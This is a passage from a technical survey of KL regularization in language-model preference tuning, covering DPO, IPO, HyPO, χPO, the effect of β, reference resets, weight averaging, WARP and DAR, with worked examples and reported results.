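A is three times as probable as B under both policies, so their DPO losses are identical, although one policy's KL from the reference is about 100 times the other's.

### Labels that all point one way

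If people prefer A to B 80% of the time and the dataset has many labels for the pair, the loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.8, which gives a margin Δ of (log 4)/β, or 13.9 nats at β = 0.1. But preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so the recorded preference is unanimous even when people would disagree. The loss then keeps falling as Δ grows, with no minimum at any finite margin.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the labels unanimously prefer one response, the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability whatever β is. In principle, RLHF with a separate reward model has the same problem, because fitting unanimous labels exactly requires an infinite gap in reward. In practice, developers regularize the reward model and it underfits, so its rewards stay finite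 and the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log odds of a preference with its probability, which can't exceed 1. The loss becomes

L = ( Δ − 1/(2β) )²

The loss (Δ − 1/(2β))² comes from counting each pair in both orders. The target for Δ is 1/β in one order and 0 in the other, and the two squared errors add up to twice the loss plus a constant. The resulting target margin is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.01, and the loss increases if training overshoots it.

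Published versions of IPO scale the loss differently, which matters when copying a setting. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives (βΔ − ½)², which has its minimum at the same margin as the original IPO loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives (βΔ − 1)², which doubles the target margin at the same β.

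### When both responses lose probability

The loss falls as the gap between the two responses' log ratios (policy to reference) widens. A policy can widen the gap by lowering the probability of both responses, as long as the rejected one falls further, and this often happens in DPO training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues explain why some decline is normal. Developers usually fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble samples from the reference, and their average log ratio is roughly the negative of the forward KL. This average starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy moves. In the researchers' experiments, quality at first improved as the preferred responses lost probability, then got worse.

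Whether the decline does harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a good outcome with three responses that share features. The reference gives each a probability of one third, and the middle response is an even blend of the other two. The only label marks the middle response as better than the third. Training therefore raises the weight on the feature that distinguishes them, which the first response has even more of. If that weight rises by 1 and the other feature's weight falls by 1, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. Both labeled responses have lost probability to the first, which is not in the dataset. If the first response is in fact the best, the model has generalized correctly.

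The same mechanism can exaggerate a trivial feature, such as length. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's responses were about twice as long as those in the data, and longer at lower values of β.

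In a worse case, probability moves to responses with the opposite meaning. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can make it less likely to refuse them. This tends to happen when the preferred and rejected responses are similar, for example, when both are refusals. The paper proposes a similarity score based on the model's internal representations of the two responses, and filtering out the pairs with the highest scores prevented the problem.

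### Responses missing from the data

A dataset can include only a tiny fraction of possible responses, and DPO constrains the others only indirectly. Song and colleagues prove that the reverse KL can be infinite as a result. Suppose the reference produces only two responses, and DPO learns implicit rewards for them that are both too low by 0.01. The equal errors leave Δ unchanged, so they don't affect the loss. But they multiply each response's probability by exp(−0.01/β), and the lost probability can go to a response that the reference never produces, which makes the reverse KL infinite. The amount lost is 9.5% at β = 0.1 and 63% at β = 0.01. If the reference gave that response a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ instead of zero, the 9.5% would add about 10.7 nats to the reverse KL.

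Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty avoids this at its optimum. The reference is itself a possible policy with no penalty, so the optimal policy must gain enough reward to pay for its KL. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, then

KL ≤ 2R/β

which is 20 nats for R = 1 and β = 0.1. The comparison assumes that the scores are bounded, but developers can ensure this by clipping them.

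Song and colleagues explain the difference in terms of coverage, C, the largest ratio of a response's probability under a policy to its probability under the reference. For both methods, the shortfall from the optimal policy is at most proportional to C times the root-mean-square error of the learned reward. For DPO, C must cover every possible policy. A policy that always gave a response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ would make C equal to 10⁵⁰, so DPO's guarantee is useless for a language model. For penalized reinforcement learning, C only has to cover policies within the KL limit, but it can still be large. IPO has the same weakness as DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO's loss has a single minimum assumes that the data covers everything the reference can produce.

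Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train a small recurrent network on a toy problem with one labeled pair of action sequences. SLiC stops pushing a pair apart once βΔ reaches 1. At β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

#### Measuring KL on the policy's own samples

One remedy is to restore the missing measurement. HyPO, the method that Song and colleagues propose, adds a reverse KL term to the DPO loss and estimates it on fresh samples from the policy. The samples need no labels or reward model. They trained two Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the results:

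| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger DPO model had moved at least 1.3 nats per token in a single pass through the data. HyPO had higher win rates and lower KLs than DPO at both model sizes, over three seeds. A higher β might also have reduced DPO's KL, so the results don't show that an explicit penalty is better than careful tuning. HyPO also limited the growth in KL over five passes through the data. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DPO lowered the score on the MT-Bench conversation test from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. HyPO is slower than DPO because it generates text during training, and its summaries had a lower win rate than PPO's.

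#### A stronger divergence

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL itself is too weak. Because KL grows with the logarithm of a probability ratio, raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1% adds only 0.09 nats. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself over the policy's samples, so the same change adds 100 to that average.

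Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the log ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, an extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With χPO, it adds less than 10 to the ratio. In the example with A, B and C, the new margin is 2.10 for the modest change but stays at 1.10 for the collapse, so the collapse now has a higher loss.

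Huang and colleagues prove that χPO needs good data coverage only for the policy one hopes to match, whereas DPO's guarantee needs it for every policy. Like DPO, χPO doesn't sample from the policy it is training, so developers must measure the KL separately.

### β and the size of the gradient

Developers usually expect a smaller β to let the policy move further. The loss depends on βΔ, so reaching a scaled margin of 5, where the model assigns the label a probability of 99.3%, requires a Δ of 50 nats at β = 0.1 and 500 nats at β = 0.01. If all 500 nats came from lowering the log-probability of a 100-token rejected response, each token would have to become about 150 times less likely on average.

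But β also multiplies the gradient. Before training, Δ is zero and the gradient of the loss with respect to Δ has a size of β/2, which is 0.05 at β = 0.1 and 0.005 at β = 0.01. The initial gradient is therefore ten times smaller at the lower value, even though Δ must grow ten times larger to reach the same loss.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that this can reverse the expected effect of β. His model of a finite run assumes that training effectively stops once the gradient for a pair falls below some tolerance τ. The final margin is then

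Δ = (1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 )

if β is more than 2τ, and zero otherwise. With τ = 0.0006, close to the values he estimated from his runs, the formula gives:

| β | Δ needed for βΔ = 5 | Initial gradient | Δ when training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.05 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 0.005 | 275 |
| 0.003 | 1,667 | 0.0015 | 462 |
| 0.002 | 2,500 | 0.001 | 424 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.0005 | 0 |

The margin rises as β falls, peaks at about 4.6τ and then drops to zero. Kruzhilov found this pattern when training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. The final KL was 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, and the policy stayed close to the reference at the smallest values of β. Because he chose τ to fit these runs, they support the shape of the curve but don't test the formula's exact predictions.

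The result depends heavily on the optimizer. These runs used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which the step size is proportional to the gradient. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a factor of β mostly cancels out. Kruzhilov still found weak updates with AdamW when β was very small. One likely reason is a small constant in AdamW's divisor, 10⁻⁸ by default, which dominates when gradients are tiny. In the SGD runs, the average gradient per weight began at about 0.008 times β, which would match the constant only when β was about one in a million, far below the values developers normally use. Weights with smaller gradients would be affected at larger values of β. The usual expectation should hold for most DPO runs, but with SGD or an extremely small β, it is worth checking that the policy has moved.

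The loss is a poor check on how far the policy has moved from its reference. Two runs on the UltraFeedback dataset, one with β = 0.01 and the other with half the learning rate and β = 0.02, had nearly identical validation losses. Yet their KLs differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points. The loss depends on the margin multiplied by β, and that product was almost the same in both runs even though the margins differed.

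Kruzhilov suggests dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant:

L = (1/β) · log( (1 + exp(−βΔ)) / 2 )

The minimum is the same as before, but the initial gradient is now ½ for every β, so one can tune β and the learning rate separately. With SGD, the change is equivalent to rescaling the learning rate, and runs with matching rates performed about the same. The change makes loss curves easier to compare, but it doesn't measure the KL on the policy's own responses.

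### Overoptimization measured against KL

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also measured how the quality of DPO models changes with KL. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each method. At the end of training and at four earlier checkpoints, GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

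For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Many low-β runs peaked after a quarter of the data, and further training raised their KL and lowered their win rate. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require a separate reward model or repeated passes through the data. With 256 posts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the evidence is the repeated pattern, not the exact location of any peak. DPO and SLiC showed a similar pattern with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogue data.

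The smallest model reached the highest KLs and began to get worse almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with IPO. IPO tended to end at a lower KL for the same β, as its finite target would suggest, but the smaller models still overoptimized with it.

They fitted the win rate with a curve from earlier research on reward models:

win rate ≈ d · (a − b·log d), where d = √KL

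The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well. The data therefore supports using √KL as the horizontal axis more than it supports this particular formula. For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate.

Longer responses explain only part of the drift. Park and colleagues added a term to the DPO loss that offsets the preference for length. With this correction, models trained at β = 0.05 wrote responses about as long as those of uncorrected models at β = 0.5, but their KL was still higher. Their win rates were also higher, by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the correction changed the relation between KL and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization.

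### Finding the best β

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tuned β for two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 pairs. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column is the share of validation pairs in which the Mistral model itself gave the better response a higher probability.

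| β | Mistral | Tulu 2 | Pairs ranked correctly by Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate | 70.4% |

The best values of β were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for both models. Halving β from its best value lowered Tulu 2's score below where it had been before DPO, and halving it again produced a model that no longer worked.

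The last column shows why a low β can help. Suppose the reference gives the worse response a log probability 30 nats higher than the better one, perhaps because it is shorter. A scaled margin of 1 changes the gap by 10 nats at β = 0.1, which leaves the worse response more probable, but by 100 nats at β = 0.01, which reverses the order. However, a low β also makes the probabilities of more tokens change drastically, which Liu and colleagues think causes the degeneration. In their tests, removing the reference from the loss did no better than DPO with a well-chosen β. A stronger model could be a better reference, but only if it was similar to the model being trained.

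*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) tested starting with a higher β and then lowering it, which a developer might try in order to avoid this sensitivity. One set of runs on Mistral 7B used β = 0.01 for 200 steps, and the other used 0.02 for 200 steps and then 0.01 for another 200. A logic score, based on how much more probability the model gave to right answers than to wrong ones, averaged +0.29 in the first set and −0.12 in the second.

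Pollanen concludes that exposure to a high β causes losses that persist after β is lowered. But the second set also trained for twice as long, and there were no runs with 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training could explain the difference. The logic score also comes from only three questions, and the comparison from five seeds. Path dependence is still plausible, because many different policies can have the same DPO loss, and the one a run reaches may depend on its route even if training continues until the loss stops falling.

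### A different β for each pair

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts β separately for each preference pair. The method estimates what the policy would be like if training had used a slightly different β by moving the policy's logits, the scores that become token probabilities, a little further from the reference's logits or a little closer to them. If moving away favors the preferred response, the method divides β by 1 + ε for that pair. If moving closer does, it divides β by 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, a β of 0.1 becomes about 0.099 or 0.101. The average of the adjusted values across the batch becomes the starting β for the next step, so β can change a lot during a run. The estimate needs no extra passes through either model because computing the DPO loss already produces the logits.

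On AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from DPO's 40.3% to 46.4% with Llama 3 8B, and from 26.8% to 35.6% with Mistral 7B. The DPO figures come from another paper's runs, so differences in tuning may account for some of the gain. IPO scored only 35.6% and 20.3% in the same comparison, which suggests that a finite target margin doesn't by itself make a better assistant. In the researchers' own runs with a Gemma model on dialogue data, ε-DPO had a higher best win rate than DPO, and it needed less KL than TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training, to reach the same win rate.

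The earlier method β-DPO gives a higher β to pairs with a large implicit reward margin, to keep the policy from moving too far on them. Lee and colleagues found that ε-DPO tends to do the opposite, giving a higher β to pairs with a small margin, and they interpret this as strengthening the training signal from confusing examples. Pollanen likewise describes a larger β as more pressure to fit the preferences, whereas Liu and colleagues describe it as a stronger pull toward the reference.

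Both descriptions can be right at different points in training. For a single pair, the gradient with respect to the margin Δ is larger at β = 0.1 than at 0.01 until Δ reaches about 31 nats. Beyond that, it is larger at 0.01, because the loss at 0.1 is already close to zero. A higher β can therefore move the policy faster in a short run and still limit how far it moves in a long one, particularly with an optimizer like SGD that doesn't rescale the gradient.

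## Resetting and averaging weights toward the initial model

Besides tuning β, a developer can control how far a policy moves by replacing or averaging weights. Three such operations are easy to confuse. A reference reset replaces the reference model with the current policy, which lets the policy move further from the initial model. A policy reset moves the policy's weights back toward the initial ones partway through training. Weight interpolation averages the initial and trained weights after training.

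Here θ denotes the policy's weights, θ₀ the initial weights, and θ_ref the reference's weights. The number c, between 0 and 1, is the share of the average that comes from the trained weights.

| Operation | Update | When | KL from the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reset | θ_ref ← θ | During training | Unchanged at first, then free to grow |
| Policy reset | θ ← (1 − c)·θ₀ + c·θ | During training | Usually falls |
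| Weight interpolation | θ_final = (1 − c)·θ₀ + c·θ | After training | Usually falls |

Resetting the reference model to the current policy drops the logged KL penalty to zero without changing the policy. If the policy was 20 nats from the initial model before the reset, it is still 20 nats away afterward.

### Why interpolated weights can work

Suppose a model's logits changed linearly with its weights. For a single choice among responses, the interpolated model would then be a weighted geometric average of the reference ρ and the trained policy π:

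π_c(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(1−c) · π(y)^c

If π is the optimal policy for coefficient β, it is proportional to ρ(y)·exp(r(y)/β), so

π_c(y) ∝ ρ(y)·exp(c·r(y)/β)

This is the optimal policy for β/c, so interpolation acts like raising β after training. In the earlier four-response example, the policy for β = 0.5 gave the hack a probability of 79% and had a gold reward of 0.32. Going halfway back to the reference gives the policy for β = 1, which has a gold reward of 0.82.

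The result is only approximate because real networks aren't linear in their weights and a long response involves many token choices, each with its own normalization. It also depends on the models between the two endpoints working at all. They often do when both endpoints come from the same pretrained model, an empirical finding called linear mode connectivity. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on this finding.

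The shared origin matters because a network's hidden units have no natural order. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x, using input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the two units changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1, and the network still computes x. But averaging the two sets of weights gives all zeros, so the averaged network always outputs zero. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point usually keep their units in matching roles. Long or aggressive training could still break the match, so a developer should evaluate several values of c instead of assuming that the model's behavior changes smoothly along the path.

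Interpolating toward the initial weights doesn't necessarily give a better tradeoff between reward and KL. If the change in weights is small, going halfway back halves the gain in reward and quarters the KL. The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL, as it tends to be during an ordinary run.

Averaging the weights of several trained policies can do better if some of their movement away from the initial model is noise. Suppose two runs each end 10 nats from the initial model. Half of that KL comes from a change that both runs share and that raises the reward, and half comes from random changes that don't affect the reward. Averaging keeps the shared change but halves the KL from the random ones, so the merged policy gets the same reward at 7.5 nats. Scaling up its weight change from the initial model until the KL is back at 10 nats would raise the gain in reward by about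 15%.

### WARP: averaging at three stages

WARP combines these ideas in RLHF. Ramé and colleagues run several reinforcement learning runs in parallel from the same initial weights. In each run, the KL penalty uses a running average of the policy's own weights as the reference, updated at every step:

θ_ref ← 0.99·θ_ref + 0.01·θ

They then merge the trained policies by spherical interpolation. For two policies, let δ₁ and δ₂ be their changes from the initial weights, and let Ω be the angle between those changes. The equal-weight merge is

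θ_merged = θ₀ + ( sin(Ω/2) / sin Ω ) · (δ₁ + δ₂)

If the two changes have the same length, the merged change has that length too. An ordinary average would be shorter, by 29% if the changes are at right angles. Spherical interpolation therefore does the stretching described in the previous example, but it preserves distance in the weights, not the KL.

The last stage interpolates between the merged policy and the initial weights. Varying the interpolation coefficient c produces models along a curve of reward against KL, and a developer can pick one to use. They can also start another round of training from an intermediate model, in which case the interpolation acts as a policy reset.

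With Gemma 7B, the first round gave a better reward–KL frontier than the individual training runs, and further rounds improved it again. Running the final model takes no more compute than running an ordinary one, but training it takes a lot because every round needs several reinforcement learning runs.

Of the three stages, only the final interpolation reliably moves the model back toward the SFT model. A given c doesn't guarantee any particular KL, so the KL still has to be measured. The running average loosens the constraint, because the initial weights' share of the reference halves every 69 steps and is below 1% after 500. Spherical merging preserves most of the movement away from the SFT model.

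### Resetting the policy during a run

Elastic Reset, a 2023 method, moves the policy back toward the initial model within a single run. According to Ackermann and colleagues, it keeps a running average of the policy's weights. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with this average and restarts the average from the initial weights.

The average retains part of the initial model. If d is the share of the old average kept at each step, then after R steps

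θ_avg = d^R · θ₀ + (1 − d^R) · (weighted average of the policies since the last reset)

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), which interpolates image models, gives the same identity. A running average that starts at the initial weights is exactly an interpolation between those weights and an average of the training path. With d = 0.99 and a reset every 100 steps, the initial weights would make up 37% of the average at each reset. With a reset every 500 steps, they would make up less than 1%, and resetting would mainly smooth the recent path.

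Resetting the policy fully to the initial weights would discard everything it had learned. Because the average includes recent policies, the model recovers quickly after each reset. In reported tests on a small translation task, writing positive film reviews and a technical question-answering chatbot built from LLaMA-7B, the method achieved higher reward with less drift for the same number of training steps. Unlike a reference reset, this procedure repeatedly pulls the policy back toward the initial model. It does not strictly limit drift, because the policy can drift between resets and carry some of that drift into the average.

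### What repeated reference resets optimize

Suppose training converges before each reference reset. In round i, the optimal policy reweights the previous one:

π_i(y) ∝ π_(i−1)(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

Substituting the same formula for each earlier round gives

π_i(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp( i·r(y)/β )

After i converged rounds at β, the policy is the same as after one round at β/i with the reference held fixed. Ackermann and colleagues give this derivation. In the example with four responses, four rounds at β = 2 have the following effect:

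| Round | Equivalent β with a fixed reference | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the initial model (nats) | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 2.01 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 3.37 | 0.32 |

The KL from the current reference never exceeds 0.27 nats, but the KL from the initial model reaches 3.37 nats and the gold reward falls below the initial model's 0.48. The penalty in each round limits only that round's movement. With a Gaussian reward, the KL from the initial model grows as the square of the number of rounds, so five rounds produce 25 times the KL of one. A developer who resets the reference should therefore keep a copy of the initial model and measure the KL from it too.

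### Reference resets on summarization

In practice, resetting the reference model can give a different policy from lowering β. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries, then trained proxy reward models on those labels. The win rates below are how often the gold reward model scores a policy's summary higher than the dataset's reference summary. TR-DPO is a version of DPO with reference resets.

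| Model | SFT only | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With resets, three of the four GRPO models gained between 8 and 16 percentage points, while the larger Qwen model gained nothing. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with resets outperformed the 2.8-billion-parameter one trained with a fixed reference.

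The researchers tuned β separately for the two GRPO methods. For the smaller Pythia model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets every 200 steps. No fixed-reference run matched the reset runs at any β. They also compared a reset run at β = 0.3 with a fixed-reference run at β = 0.06. According to the formula, the two should match after about 1,200 steps. Their proxy rewards were similar at that point, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

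Starting with a strong penalty and then relaxing it does not fully explain why resets help. One experiment kept the reference fixed and lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i, which gives the same sequence of optimal policies as the resets. This schedule did better than a constant β but worse than the resets. The difference must therefore come from how training moves between optima, or from rounds that stop before reaching them.

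The gains were less consistent on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. Resets reached a win rate of 17.4% with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 16.9% for an ordinary KL penalty. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the largest they trained, resets scored 49.2% and the ordinary penalty 52.8%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they repeated the whole process three times, including SFT and reward modeling:

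| Repeat | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| 2 | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 38.5% | 42.4% |

The averages are 30.4% and 30.6%, so resets made no overall difference there. This may be partly because the runs were short. The 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models trained for at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at the usual interval of 200. In a separate test on summarization, longer intervals generally worked better, but 400-step intervals took too much compute to use throughout.

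#### The explanation by flatter optima

Ackermann and colleagues think resets help by leading the policy to flatter optima, where small changes to the weights barely reduce the reward. They argue that if the true reward changes smoothly, similar responses should have similar rewards. A sharp peak in the proxy reward, where a trivial change in formatting greatly changes the score, is therefore likely to be an error. A policy at a flat optimum produces fewer pairs of similar responses with such different scores.

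They tracked this in a run with the smaller Pythia model. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly, then the gradient shrank once the reward had leveled off. To measure sharpness, they changed the weights slightly in 32 random ways and recorded the largest drop in reward. Sharpness fell along with the gradient, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's samples. The next round therefore started from a policy whose samples the reward model could score more accurately. This would explain why longer rounds help, since much of the improvement came after the reward had stopped rising.

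The correlation alone doesn't show that flatness caused the better summaries, because several things change together as a round converges. Gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients directly, provides stronger support. In a test with the smaller Qwen model using strong regularization, the reward model was more accurate on the policy's samples after training than before. The researchers didn't see this with resets or an ordinary KL penalty.

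The mathematical argument also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens. Applying the argument to language models requires a measure of how similar two responses are and a true reward that is smooth under that measure, but changing one digit can make a correct mathematics answer wrong. The argument also doesn't cover proxy rewards that are wrong over a broad, flat region, where favoring flatness could encourage reward hacking. The researchers suggest a second reason why resets beat the β schedule: the penalty after a reset keeps the policy near the good region it has just found. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

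### Reference resets in DPO

TR-DPO (trust-region DPO) replaces the reference in the DPO loss with the current policy at regular intervals. A variant uses a running average of the policy instead. At each full reset, the margin between the preferred and rejected responses returns to zero because the policy and reference are identical again. Training then increases the margin again.

In the earlier example of an 80% preference, DPO's target margin at β = 0.1 is 13.9 nats. After three converged rounds, the total margin from the initial model is 41.6 nats, the same as in a single round with β a third as large. Resets also remove the ceiling in IPO, because each round at β = 0.1 adds another 5 nats to the target.

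The method is meant to counter DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. In the summarization experiments, it changed the win rate by less than 2 percentage points in either direction. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets help less here because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid. In Lee and colleagues' comparison with ε-DPO, TR-DPO needed more KL, as one would expect of a method that keeps moving its reference.

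### References that follow the policy

A running average moves the reference a little at a time:

θ_ref ← d·θ_ref + (1 − d)·θ

Zhang and Ba analyze this rule for small movements, assuming that the reward keeps pushing the weights in the same direction. Let u be the distance that the reward alone would move the policy in one step, and let s be the fraction of the gap to the reference that the penalty closes. The gap then changes as

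new gap = (d − s) · gap + u

and settles at u/(1 − d + s).

With a fixed reference (d = 1) and s = 0.04, the policy stops 25u from the initial model, where the penalty cancels the push from the reward. With d = 0.99 and the same s, the gap between the policy and the reference settles at 20u, but both models keep moving by 0.2u per step. After 1,000 steps, the policy is about 216u from where it started. The running average limits the policy's speed and its distance from the reference, but not its distance from the initial model.

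The rule is stable as long as s is less than 1 + d in every direction of the weights. If s is larger than d but within this limit, the policy repeatedly overshoots the reference before settling. The limit is 2 for a fixed reference and 1.99 for d = 0.99, so the moving reference barely affects stability. The moving reference also needs no extra memory, since an ordinary KL penalty already requires a second set of weights.

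Zhang and Ba tested running averages on tasks with reliable rewards. On six sets of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 50.3% with GRPO and 52.8% with their method. They credit the gain to the moving reference. On question answering with a search engine, changing only the reference raised GRPO's average from 31.2% to 34.8%. When they also used the more precise top-k KL estimate, the best setting was d = 0.99 with an update every 10 steps. With these settings, the initial weights' share of the reference halves about every 690 steps, ten times as slowly as in WARP.

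They also found that training could collapse when it updated all of a model's weights, unless β was slightly above zero. A reference that follows the policy can therefore stabilize training even when it does little to keep the policy near the initial model. But these experiments don't show how well a moving reference protects against a flawed reward model, where distance from the initial model matters more.

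### References between the initial and current policy

A reference can also follow the policy without losing its link to the initial model. The method DAR, from He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, uses two KL penalties, one toward the initial model ρ and one toward the recent policy π_t:

β · ( α·KL(π‖ρ) + (1 − α)·KL(π‖π_t) )

The two log ratios combine into one, so this equals β times a single KL, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on π. The reference in that single KL is proportional to

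ρ(y)^α · π_t(y)^(1−α)

With α = 1, this is an ordinary fixed reference, and with α = 0 it is a reference reset at every step. For values in between, the optimal policy in each round is

π(y) ∝ ρ(y)^α · π_t(y)^(1−α) · exp( r(y)/β )

Repeating this step shows how far the policy can eventually go. At the point where a new round no longer changes anything, π and π_t are equal, and solving for π gives

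π(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/(αβ) )

The policy therefore approaches the optimum for a fixed reference with coefficient αβ. With β = 0.05 and α = 0.1, values that appear in the paper's tests, the equivalent coefficients after different numbers of converged rounds are:

| Rounds | Fixed reference | Mixed reference, α = 0.1 | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.01 |
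| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0077 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.001 |

For the first few rounds, the mixed reference allows almost as much movement as resets do. After that, the pull toward the initial model stops the equivalent coefficient from falling below 0.005. DAR normalizes the rewards within each batch, so this limit applies to normalized rewards.

He et al. first added the second penalty to PPO. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 models to be helpful, with a 72-billion-parameter model as judge. The win rate over the initial model rose from 80.9% to 88.4%, or to 90.4% when they also kept PPO's usual limit on updates. DAR itself replaces reinforcement learning with weighted fine-tuning. It trains on responses sampled from the current policy, giving more weight to those with a high reward and less to those that have become much more probable than under the initial model.

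DAR's win rate against the initial model averaged 92.4% across summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. Most of the difference came from summarization, where DAR scored 98.3% and GRPO 83.0%. The two methods scored almost the same on harmlessness. The mixed reference doesn't account for all of the gain, because a reinforcement learning version with the same two penalties became unstable and its reward collapsed.

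Rewards and response lengths rose as α fell. At α = 0, with no pull toward the initial model, the policy wrote unnecessarily long responses and failed to end 8% of them properly.

DAR's reported advantage on the reward–KL frontier is harder to interpret than its win rates because the horizontal axis shows the mixed penalty for DAR but the KL from the initial model for the other methods. A policy that is 20 nats from the initial model and 0.5 nats from the recent policy has a mixed penalty of only 2.45 nats at α = 0.1. DAR may still have the better frontier, but a fair comparison would measure every method's KL from the initial model.

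A reference can also combine several models and stay fixed during training. Chegini et al. (2024), in *Model Soup for Better RLHF*, use a weight-averaged model as the reference for PPO. They report that it allowed larger KL divergences without loss of stability and consistently outperformed ordinary PPO with Llama 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B. Because this reference is fixed, it limits how far the policy can move from the averaged model, but the KL from any of the original models has to be measured separately.

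## Comparing methods by reward at equal KL

Whether a method adjusts β, resets the reference or averages weights, it can often raise its reward simply by moving further from the initial model. If the gain in reward is proportional to the square root of KL, a run that ends at 16 nats gains twice as much as one that ends at 4 nats, even if the only difference is that it ran longer. Rafailov and colleagues therefore argue that a slightly higher reward at a much higher KL isn't necessarily an improvement. The usual solution is to compare methods by their reward–KL frontiers, meaning the best reward each method reaches at each KL from the reference.

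### How to build a frontier

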